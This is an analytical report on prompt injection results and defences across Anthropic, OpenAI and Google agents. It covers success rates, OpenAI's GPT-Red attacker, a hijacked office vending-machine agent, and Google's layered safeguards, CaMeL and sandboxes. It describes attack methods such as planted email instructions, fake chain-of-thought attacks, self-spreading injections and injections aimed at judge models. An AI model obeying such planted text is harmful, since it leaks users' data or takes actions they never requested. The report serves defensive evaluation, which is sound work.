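None of the coding attacks, and perhaps none of the others, were written to target Opus 5. To get attacks aimed at its newest model, Anthropic usually runs a live bug bounty, a contest that pays people for successful attacks. It introduced the bounty with the Opus 4.8 card and repeated it for Sonnet 5. The Opus 5 bounty was still being set up when that model's card came out, and Anthropic promised to add the results later.

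In the Sonnet 5 round, expert red-teamers had one week to attack a set of anonymous models in 11 new scenarios, covering coding, computer use and agents that call tools. The Claude models ran without safeguards. Anthropic reports that 0.19% of attacks succeeded against each of Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model in the contest was 14.29%. Mythos 5 was not included because Anthropic had withdrawn it in response to a US export control directive.

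Opus 4.8 looks much safer in this contest than in the Shade test. In coding, people succeeded against it in 0.41% of attempts, while Shade succeeded in 7.03% with thinking on. This gap doesn't show that people are worse attackers, because each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, while failed attempts kept counting and lowered the success rate. Shade had also practised on its 40 scenarios, whereas the contestants were seeing theirs for the first time.

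The bounty is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve. Its absence from the Opus 5 card at publication is still a real gap, because it is the only one of these tests in which people are known to have adjusted their attacks to the newest model.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

Anthropic's reporting has become more detailed since late 2025, but changes in the tests make it hard to follow a single number over time.

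With Opus 4.5, Anthropic published results for browser use against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The company's older safeguards barely lowered the attack success rate, from 8.0% without safeguards to 7.6%, while improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%. The rate counted only attacks that the model encountered, a problem Anthropic later solved by choosing environments in which the agent always sees the attack.

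The Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026 reported results separately by surface, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. According to VentureBeat, attacks never succeeded in coding. In computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time with thinking on. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, so they are almost certainly the shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, in the computer-use test that Anthropic still used in July.

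That test is the clearest evidence of progress. The 14 scenarios apparently stayed the same, and without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of them against Opus 4.6, 7 against Opus 4.8 and 1 against Opus 5. Part of the gain may come from training on similar tasks. In the July card, Anthropic says the browser environments never appear in training, but it does not say the same of these 14 scenarios.

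No coding attacks succeeded in February, but a few months later Shade succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with thinking on and 38 with it off. The model may have become worse at resisting attacks, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios are more likely explanations, since Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.6 in computer use. Either way, the February result can't be assumed to hold for later models or tests.

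The browser results are the hardest to compare over time. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's figures, gives rates without safeguards of 80.41% for Opus 4.6, 55.41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68% for Mythos Preview, an early version of the Mythos line. It describes the last figure as one scenario in 148, and the other percentages also match whole numbers of scenarios out of 148. By July the test had 129 scenarios, and attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of them. The increase may reflect a severe regression, or the later test may have contained much harder attacks. Anthropic does not discuss the difference in the July card, and the published figures are not enough to determine the cause.

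### Opus 5.5 and later

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant. Users can no longer turn thinking off (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026), so results without thinking are no longer relevant to them. Anthropic also added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run.

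The same card reports that, without the safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, although it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, at least in some circumstances. A model can thus get better at resisting planted text while getting worse at refusing malicious users, and a developer whose agent takes requests from the public needs a model that does both.

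Haiku 5.5, a smaller model for quick and repetitive work, followed in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mainly in scenarios where the agent operates a graphical interface. A company that chooses the smaller model to save money should check those scenarios first.

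Anthropic announced its next large release on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The release consists of one underlying model with two levels of safeguards against misuse. Its system card again has a section on prompt injection in agents, as Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows.

Readers can now compare Anthropic's claims with Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a ranking that Gray Swan says it funds independently and controls editorially. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the tracker's figures for the chance that at least one of 15 indirect attacks succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Claude models close behind, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3%. In Anthropic's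 own comparison in July, no rival had a rate below 16.5%. The tracker may use different attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Claude's lead over its best competitor seems to have disappeared within months.

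## OpenAI's system cards: robustness scores and later updates

OpenAI reports prompt injection results as robustness scores, the share of attacks a model resists. A score of 0.963 means that 3.7% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI has published fewer of these figures than Anthropic. During 2026, it replaced its main tests and changed at least one score after publishing it.

### ChatGPT agent, a card for a product

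OpenAI published the *ChatGPT agent System Card* in July 2025. ChatGPT agent combined a remote browser, a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connectors, which link the agent to a user's accounts in services such as Google Drive. These tools gave it all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

OpenAI gave the terminal only limited network access. If instructions on a web page cause the agent to run a program that uploads a private file, the upload still fails if the terminal can't reach the attacker's server. But the agent might still use its browser to paste the file's text into a form on the attacker's page. OpenAI also kept the controls from Operator, its earlier browsing agent, and added others because the new product had a terminal and would reach more people.

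A company that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model has to set its own restrictions on the terminal, but OpenAI already trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about which actions need the user's approval. Developers can write their own version of the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.00 on confirming financial transactions, 0.98 on high-stakes messages and 0.94 on other actions. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.93 in the same categories.

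These scores measure how the model usually behaves, and a hijacked model may behave differently. A developer whose agent can spend money should make the harness require approval before any payment goes through.

### Scores on known attacks

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) both report scores on a test of known attacks on connectors. OpenAI plants instructions in a tool's output and measures how well the model resists them. The GPT-5.6 card adds a second test, with stronger attacks of the same kind aimed at web search and function calling (the model's requests to use a developer's tools).

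| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4-thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 in April, 1.000 in July | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

In April, OpenAI reported that attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against GPT-5.5, up from 0.2% against its predecessor, GPT-5.4-thinking. By July, GPT-5.5's robustness score, which is higher when fewer attacks succeed, had risen to 1.000. OpenAI did not comment on either change.

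OpenAI warns that scores for older models come from recent versions and may differ slightly from those at launch. But the three earlier models' scores did not change, while GPT-5.5's scores also changed on unrelated tests, sometimes for the worse. For example, its score in simulated conversations about mental health fell from 0.981 to 0.820. OpenAI probably reran the tests on GPT-5.5 and copied the older models' scores from the previous card. A company that adopted GPT-5.5 in April can't tell whether the model became more secure or the test changed.

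The second test is more informative because the models have not yet reached the top of the scale. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than GPT-5.4-thinking but still failed to resist 9% of the attacks. Terra, a cheaper model, did better than Sol, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of attacks, so the difference may be due to chance.

Both tests use attacks that OpenAI already knew about, so even a perfect score has the limits of any fixed test.

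### GPT-Red, an automated attacker

To address this problem, OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post from 15 July, explains that GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models train at the same time. Each scenario specifies which text GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red receives a reward when its attack works. The defender receives one when it resists the attack and completes its original task, so it can't get rewards by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

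OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors in the same way for each production model since GPT-5.3. One predecessor discovered attacks that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which, judging by the name, imitate the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, a success rate close to 10% would still be a serious weakness.

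To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI built a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts on either side. This matters because one successful attack is enough to count a scenario, and a program can keep trying long after people have stopped. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-Red finds vulnerabilities that people miss, but weaker evidence that it is more skilful per attempt.

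OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real agent, a vending machine in its office that Andon Labs had built. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live machine and achieved all three of its goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. For a small company, this is probably the most useful experiment in the post, because the target was a finished agent with its own harness and the attacker did not have full knowledge of either. It also shows how much an attacker gains from practising on a good replica.

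OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it. This is reasonable, but it means outside developers can't run GPT-Red on their own agents. They benefit from it only through the training of OpenAI's models.

#### The results added in August

On 3 August, OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red to the web version of the GPT-5.6 card. In the direct test, a user tries to override a higher-ranking message, such as the developer's instructions. In the indirect test, the attacker uses text from a tool to try to make the agent do something outside the user's request. The attacker controls only one message in each test. OpenAI calculates the success rate per attempt by dividing successful attacks by queries to the defending model.

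The direct attacks succeeded against Sol 0.05% of the time, as OpenAI had already reported in July. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI's next major system card confirms the figure for Sol, listing its robustness as 96.23%. The figures for Terra and Luna come only from the TechRepublic article.

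This is a better test than the one for connectors because GPT-Red adapts to its target. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The July post says that the scenarios used to measure progress were held out of training, but the attacker was the same, so the 3.77% may underestimate how often an attacker with a different style would succeed.

### Why attacks through tools succeed more often

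Indirect attacks succeeded against Sol about 75 times as often as direct ones. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap, but its definitions suggest a reason. In a direct attack, a higher-ranking message contains the rule the user wants to break, and the model has to notice the conflict and follow the rule. In an indirect attack, there may be no written rule against the harmful action, so the model has to work out what the user's request covers.

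This can be hard even for a careful reader. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to get a downloaded project running. The user wants the agent to follow the installation instructions in the project's files, so it can't ignore every instruction it finds there. An attacker can add a step that looks like the others but sends the user's passwords to an outside server.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes the gap to the model receiving instructions and outside content in a single stream. That is a real weakness, but it can't explain the gap by itself, because developer and user messages share that stream too.

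Some of the gap may also come from the tests, because OpenAI used different scenarios for direct and indirect attacks, and the indirect ones may be harder to defend. But indirect attacks also succeeded much more often than direct ones in Gray Swan's ART competition, so the pattern is not unique to GPT-Red.

A developer should use the figure that fits the agent. The direct rate of 0.05% matters for a customer service agent that must follow company policy while strangers type to it, but it is nearly irrelevant for an agent that reads email, web pages or code.

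### OpenAI's 96% and Anthropic's 20%

In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported how often attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on the IPI benchmark, Gray Swan's fixed set of indirect attacks. The success rate was 3.1% for a single attempt, and the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 20.0%. OpenAI's robustness score of 96.23% is also for a single attempt. It corresponds to a success rate of 3.77%, slightly higher than Anthropic's 3.1%.

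The close match is partly a coincidence. GPT-Red wrote the attacks in OpenAI's test, while people targeting other models wrote the IPI attacks. Sol may also have had extra safeguards from OpenAI's public service in Anthropic's test. The results for the smaller models show how much these differences can matter.

| Model | OpenAI's indirect test with GPT-Red, success per attempt | Anthropic's IPI results, success within 15 attempts |
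|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The three models rank in the opposite order in Anthropic's test, where Luna is the least robust rather than the most robust, as it is in OpenAI's. Counting repeated attempts probably doesn't explain the reversal. Even if attempts were independent, a rate of 2.94% per attempt would become only about 36% over 15 attempts, and Anthropic's figure for Luna is higher.

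One possible explanation is that training on GPT-Red's attacks made the smaller models more resistant to GPT-Red but didn't help as much against other attacks. The published figures can't confirm this. Still, a company that wants to save money by using Luna should give weight to the second column, because OpenAI's test alone would suggest that the cheapest model is also the safest.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and chose to publish a benchmark on which its own models did best, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic treated Sol unfairly, since the single-attempt rate it reported for Sol is lower than the one OpenAI published. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it built the attacker, trained the defender and reported the score.

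### GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that robustness to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The attack success rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra scored 99.99% on direct attacks. The company's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" but leaves out the figures.

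OpenAI continued to train against GPT-Red, so the doubt about a familiar attacker applies to Astra as well. OpenAI could reduce this doubt by testing with an attacker it had not used to generate training data, as it did for half the prompts in a jailbreak test described in the same card. It does not describe a similar split for its internal prompt injection tests. OpenAI also tested Astra with Gray Swan, whose attacks should be less familiar to the model.

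The jailbreak section also uses a better measure. OpenAI reports how often the model withstands every one of a given number of attempts, which shows how much an attacker gains by persisting. For GPT-Red's prompt injections, OpenAI reports only the average per query, so readers can't work out how often the model would withstand many attempts.

With the Astra card, OpenAI dropped both older tests, saying that recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to perfect to be useful. This is clearly true of the connectors test but less clear for the search and function-calling test, on which the July version of Sol scored 0.910. In its earlier GPT-Red post, OpenAI used "saturated" for scores above 97%. Astra may well have passed that mark, but OpenAI should have published a final score before retiring the test, as Anthropic did with ART.

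Astra's results do not apply to the cheaper models in its family. OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the card on 22 September. Cross gives their indirect robustness as 97.13% and 95.80%, and Sol's direct robustness as 99.99%. These figures may be unreliable, because Cross took the indirect ones from a blog's analysis of the card and dates OpenAI's report to 7 October, two weeks after the appendix appeared. If they are right, indirect attacks succeed about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra. GPT-6 Luna's attack success rate would also be higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's (4.20% compared with 2.94%), though a stronger version of GPT-Red could explain the increase.

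Success rates also don't measure what happens after an attack succeeds. Cross relays a report from Adversa AI that OpenAI's red team, working in simulated environments, found injections that copy themselves into an agent's email replies, files and Slack posts. Greshake and colleagues had warned of this kind of worm in 2023. In an office where agents read each other's output, one successful injection could lead to many more, so a low success rate for a single agent could understate the risk to the whole office.

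### What changed after release

OpenAI openly updates its system cards after publishing them and discloses its own errors, which few companies do. When it previewed GPT-5.6, it promised a new version of the card for the general release, which followed on 9 July. The Astra card has a dated change log. In September, OpenAI used the log to record a correction to health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, as well as new limits on what it claimed for its alignment tests.

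The August addition to the GPT-5.6 card was valuable for the same reason. The earlier connector results had given an impression of near perfection, and the addition reported how often an adaptive attacker succeeded. But it came 25 days after the general release. A company choosing a model for an email agent on 9 July could see that Sol resisted 100% of known connector attacks, to three decimal places, and about 91% of the stronger ones. The card did not yet report that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded nearly 4% of the time.

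OpenAI probably could have told buyers about GPT-5.6's robustness sooner. It had used GPT-Red to train the model before the release, but did not publish the 0.05% rate for direct attacks until six days after it. The text of that post does not give the corresponding rate for indirect attacks, which most buyers of an agent need. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the delay, such as unfinished checks on the scoring, but it published the more favorable number first. It seems to have fixed this problem with Astra, since the change log lists no later addition of prompt injection results.

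Updates also make a card harder to cite. The web version of the GPT-5.6 card includes the August results and the PDF does not, although both are dated 9 July. The unannounced change to the GPT-5.5 score is worse, because readers can notice it only by comparing two cards. A buyer who relies on a score should save a copy of the card and record the date and exact model version.

The version matters because a model can change while its name stays the same. On 6 August, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, while Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. A separate card for the August versions, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports a score of 1.000 for Sol on connectors. It also describes the harder test of search and function calling but reports no score on that test. OpenAI writes that Luna performs as well as earlier models, but the table has no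 column for Luna.

OpenAI ran the safety tests in that card at the lowest reasoning settings because most ChatGPT users use those settings. That is sensible for a chat product, but the card is a poor guide to the safety of a coding agent that runs the July version of Sol and reasons for much longer.

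## Google's accounts of how Gemini agents are defended

Google has published a detailed description of the defences around its Gemini agent, but the description contains no failure rates. Google's research papers do contain measurements, though for older models and a prototype.

Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* (November 2026) follows one task through every layer of defence. A user gets an unexpectedly high electricity bill of $389 and asks Gemini to find out why by checking the utility's website and past statements in their email. Gemini traces the cost to a heat pump that switches on at around 4 p.m., when electricity is most expensive.

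### An electricity bill, layer by layer

Gemini opens the utility's website and runs code inside Agent Compute Engine, a Google Cloud service that gives agents small virtual machines with hardware isolation. This isolation is a fixed limit, so if Gemini downloads a malicious file, the file should stay inside the virtual machine. The isolation does not protect the user's mailbox, because Gemini needs access to it for this task.

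Next, Gemini reads the old bills. One of the emails might be a fake promotion with hidden instructions to collect details from the inbox and send them to an outside link. Classifiers scan emails, web pages, search results and files before they reach the planner, the part of Gemini that decides what to do next. The model also checks for injections as it reads. Both layers depend on a model's judgement. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, when Gemini detects something suspicious, the user may see a warning and an answer without the suspicious content, or get no answer from that content at all. A false alarm could therefore remove a genuine bill from the investigation.

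If Gemini misses the hidden text, it may try to open a web address that contains the stolen details. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to, and Google also uses Safe Browsing, its service for flagging dangerous sites. The fixed rules are probably the most useful layer against this attack, because persuasive wording has no effect on them. But Google doesn't publish the rules, so readers can't tell whether they resemble a list of approved addresses or a list of known bad ones, which would be much less strict.

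Gemini then writes scripts to read the bills and compare hourly use with prices. A layer called Policy Guardian inspects commands, file edits and scripts before they run. Fixed rules let routine operations through quickly, while a language model judges doubtful or riskier ones against the user's request and the session history. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user, or tell the planner to try a safer approach. It also guards against ordinary mistakes, such as when an agent's script fails and the agent then tries a command that changes files outside its task.

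Another layer, Action Safety Agent, covers Gemini's actions on websites and in connected tools. Before Gemini changes anything there, this layer compares the user's request, the steps so far and the exact details of the action. If the action would have serious consequences, the layer asks the user to confirm it, even if they have chosen "Always allow" for that site. Gemini can still compare electricity tariffs or draft a message to the utility without interrupting the user. Seeing fewer requests should make people less likely to approve them unread.

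Finally, Gemini hands control to the user at sign-in pages, and the user hands it back after signing in. Google's password manager can fill in the password without showing it to the models. This protects the password, but a hijacked agent could still act inside the signed-in account unless another defense stops it.

| Layer | Fixed rule or model's judgement |
|---|---|
| Agent Compute Engine | Fixed isolation |
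| Classifiers on incoming content | Model's judgement |
| Checks in the model | Model's judgement |
| Outbound link rules | Fixed rules |
| Policy Guardian | Fixed rules for routine commands, a model's judgement for the rest |
| Action Safety Agent | Probably a model's judgement, since Google calls it an agent |
| User takeover | The user signs in; Google doesn't explain how Gemini recognises the page |

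Google gives no failure rate for any defense layer, or for all of them together. Before launch, its red teams planted injections in shared documents, emails and web pages, then checked whether Gemini would leak private data, bypass confirmations or abuse the sandbox. Google turned their findings into automated tests that it runs continuously, but it doesn't report how many attacks worked. Anthropic's browser test also has limits, but it compares the same agent with and without safeguards.

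The layers that use a model as a judge may also have a weakness. Policy Guardian's judge reads the session history, and Action Safety Agent considers the steps taken so far. If either record includes text from outside sources, an injection could reach the judge as well as the planner, for example by claiming that the user has already approved a payment. Google doesn't say whether it removes such text first.

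Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

### What Google DeepMind measured in 2025

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind measured how well the model itself resists such attacks. In the test, an assistant can read and send email, and its conversation with the user contains something private, such as a passport number. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which an attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private detail to the attacker.

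Programs write the attacks and improve them by trial and error. One program prompts a language model to write an injection, measures how close Gemini came to following it, and prompts for a better one. Another starts with a blunt request, adds random fragments of text, and keeps those that make Gemini more likely to comply. A third rewrites the injection in ordinary language, using only Gemini's visible responses as feedback. The first two produce stronger attacks than most criminals could, because they use probabilities from inside the system. Google DeepMind runs such attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

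Google also used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions and carry on with the user's request. The success rate of old attacks fell from 92% to 18% after this training. Adding Warning, a defence that puts a caution in the model's prompt, lowered it to 6.2%.

The drop from 92% to 18% is encouraging, but nobody had adapted the attacks to the newly trained model. When the programs adapted their attacks to Gemini 2.5, some attacks succeeded much more often. Nasr and colleagues later found the same pattern in other defences.

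Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in Gray Swan's competition on indirect attacks. These results don't conflict, because Google DeepMind was comparing Gemini 2.5 with earlier Gemini models. Its test also covered only one kind of harm, the theft of private details by email, while participants in the competition attacked coding and computer-use agents too. A company choosing between developers would have learned more from the competition.

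### CaMeL, a defence that assumes the model can be fooled

Training makes a model harder to fool, but the defence still depends on the model not following injected instructions. Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced a different approach, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as an example of Willison's dual LLM pattern, in which one language model plans and another reads untrusted text.

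Suppose a user asks an agent to find the total on their latest electricity bill and send it to their accountant, whose address is in a recent email. CaMeL works like this:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the bill, extracts the total, finds the accountant's address and sends the total there.
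2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a value from an email, the second model reads the email and returns that value. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may see it. If the program combines two values, the result carries the labels of both.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. If a policy forbids the call, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

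If the bill contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the instruction may influence the second model, but that model can only return a wrong total. The program has no step for forwarding the inbox, and nothing in the bill can add one.

The labels deal with a subtler attack, in which someone pretends to be the accountant and supplies a false address. The program then runs exactly as planned but sends the total to the wrong person. A policy can prevent this by requiring the user's approval whenever a recipient's address comes from an email. A sandbox would not help much, because if it permits outgoing mail, an attacker can still use an injected instruction to steal data in a plausible email, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. CaMeL checks where the data in each email came from as well as whether the agent may send email.

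CaMeL can't make untrusted information true. If the attacker changes the total on the bill, the accountant receives the wrong total.

#### What CaMeL costs

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with what its creators call provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The first version of the paper gave CaMeL's result as 67%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences: limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues' automated search almost always defeated the last two.

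"Provable" means that the protection follows from how the interpreter and the policies work, so it doesn't depend on which attacks somebody tried. It still depends on the interpreter having no serious bugs and on the policies being right. In the accountant example, a policy that lets the agent send bills to any address would be useless, however well the interpreter enforced it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the choice of Python, because some of its features make programs hard to analyse before they run, which makes it hard to give strong guarantees about where data can go. It recommends a simpler language made for security.

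Other developers can use CaMeL's code, but Google released it as research code for reproducing the paper's results and warns that the interpreter probably contains bugs. A small company could learn from the design or build a prototype on the code, but should not treat it as a finished security product.

Google's November post doesn't mention CaMeL, and the electricity bill example suggests why an assistant for the general public might not use it in this form. CaMeL's planning model must write the program before any of the documents have been read. An agent investigating a bill has to choose its next step based on what it finds, and it can't know in advance that it will need to compare when a heat pump runs with the utility's peak prices. CaMeL is much better suited to a company whose agent does the same few tasks every day. The seven-point loss on AgentDojo may therefore understate how much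 CaMeL reduces performance on open-ended work and overstate it for routine work.

Teams of agents are harder to protect because an injection can pass from one agent to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* studies this problem in a setting where an attacker plants instructions in a company's database.

### Gemini's cards and safety reports

Neither the 2025 research nor the November post gives a rate for the models Google sells now. A buyer would expect to find one in those models' cards and reports.

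In October 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates a browser. Its announcement described a safety service outside the model that assesses each proposed action before it runs. According to the announcement, developers could also make the agent refuse high-stakes actions or ask the user first. The safety service resembles the later Action Safety Agent, but the announcement included no measurements of how well these protections work.

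In May 2026, VentureBeat compared several companies' disclosures and found no prompt injection rate for Gemini 3. The model card listed prompt injection under mitigations, and Google claimed stronger resistance in its launch materials but gave no number. Google also reported on Gemini 3 under its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That report included red-teaming for those risks but not for prompt injection. Google had disclosed more a year earlier, when Google DeepMind published attack success rates for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5.

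VentureBeat's finding may still be true of Gemini 3, but it no longer describes Google's newest models. At the end of September, Google gave a first group of customers access to Gemini 4 Argon. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, Google called Argon its most resilient model yet against indirect prompt injection, but again gave no number. When Google opened Argon to the public about two weeks later, the Italian technology site Punto Informatico reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model followed injected instructions in 0.7% of test cases.

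Google also published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in his review *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 217 pages, compared with 14 for the model card. The report's summary says that Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios" and did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mowshowitz considers Argon's resistance world class, but he complains that Google switches between two older models for comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always wins.

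The 0.7% is hard to interpret because Punto Informatico doesn't report who or what attacked the model, how many attempts they made, or whether any safeguards were on. If 0.7% is the success rate of a single attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 10% of the time. The corresponding figure for Argon in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is 2.3%. The 0.7% and 2.3% could both be right if Google used stronger attacks or if most successes came from a few weak scenarios, but the press report gives no evidence favoring either explanation.

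The tracker's figure is more useful to a buyer because it includes the number of attempts and comes from a company that doesn't sell Gemini. It supports Google's claim that Argon is unusually robust. Older Gemini models that companies still use may not be as secure. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, did much worse than Claude Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's bug bounty.

### What Google offers to other developers

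A company that builds an agent on Gemini benefits from the model's training. The November post presents Policy Guardian and Action Safety Agent as parts of Google's own assistant and doesn't offer them to other developers. Some of the other protections have counterparts that customers can use. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) lists Agent Compute Engine among the Google Cloud environments where agents run, and it also lists new tools for managing agents' credentials.

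The closest counterpart to Action Safety Agent is semantic governance policies, a service Google offers as a preview. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) explains that a language model compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with rules the company has written in plain language. If the call fails either check, the service replaces it with a denial message.

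In Google's example, a company's finance team uses an agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. The company has one rule, which is that unreleased quarterly results may be sent only to addresses inside the company. The service lets the agent email the results to the financial controller but blocks an email to an outside investor. It also stops the agent from following hidden instructions in a planning document to delete drafts, because the user never asked for deletions.

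Google acknowledges the service's limits. The judge's verdicts may vary, so Google recommends that customers first run the service without blocking anything and review the results. The judge can also use only the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. For example, if a rule depends on the date of an earnings release, the developer has to put that date in the agent's instructions. The service doesn't check streamed responses, which reach the agent piece by piece as the model produces them, so it wouldn't protect an agent that uses streaming. Google doesn't appear to have published a failure rate for this service either, but customers can measure one on their own tasks because the service logs each verdict with the judge's reasons.

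Google has also released the code for a customer support agent that relies more on fixed rules. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes an attack on it in which a customer with a $149 order demands a $10,000 refund and asks the agent to run code that reveals secret keys.

Three protections outside the model limit the damage. The agent must sign each change to the database, a sandbox without network access runs any code the agent writes, and a gateway applies fixed rules to requests and tool calls. A signature shows which agent recorded a refund and reveals later tampering, but a hijacked agent can still sign an improper $10,000 refund. The gateway can stop that refund with a transaction limit. The limit is the easiest part of the design for a small company to copy because it takes a few lines of code, and it works even if the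 model treats everything the customer says as true.

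## Sandboxes: published designs and code for limiting what an agent can reach

Google's refund agent runs the code it writes inside a sandbox that has no network access. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA have also released sandbox code. This code is more directly useful to a small company than most attack success rates, because a sandbox imposes the same limits whichever model runs inside it.

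### How a sandbox works

A good sandbox gives an agent access to little beyond what its task requires. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug on a programmer's laptop needs the project's folder, a website that supplies code libraries, and a token (a secret string that works like a password) for the company's code-hosting account.

The operating system checks each attempt to read or write a file against a list of permitted folders. The agent has no direct route to the internet, so its requests go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards them only to approved addresses. Any program the agent starts is under the same limits, so the agent can't get around them by writing a script. The sandbox must also restrict which outside programs the agent can contact, because one of them could take a forbidden action on its behalf.

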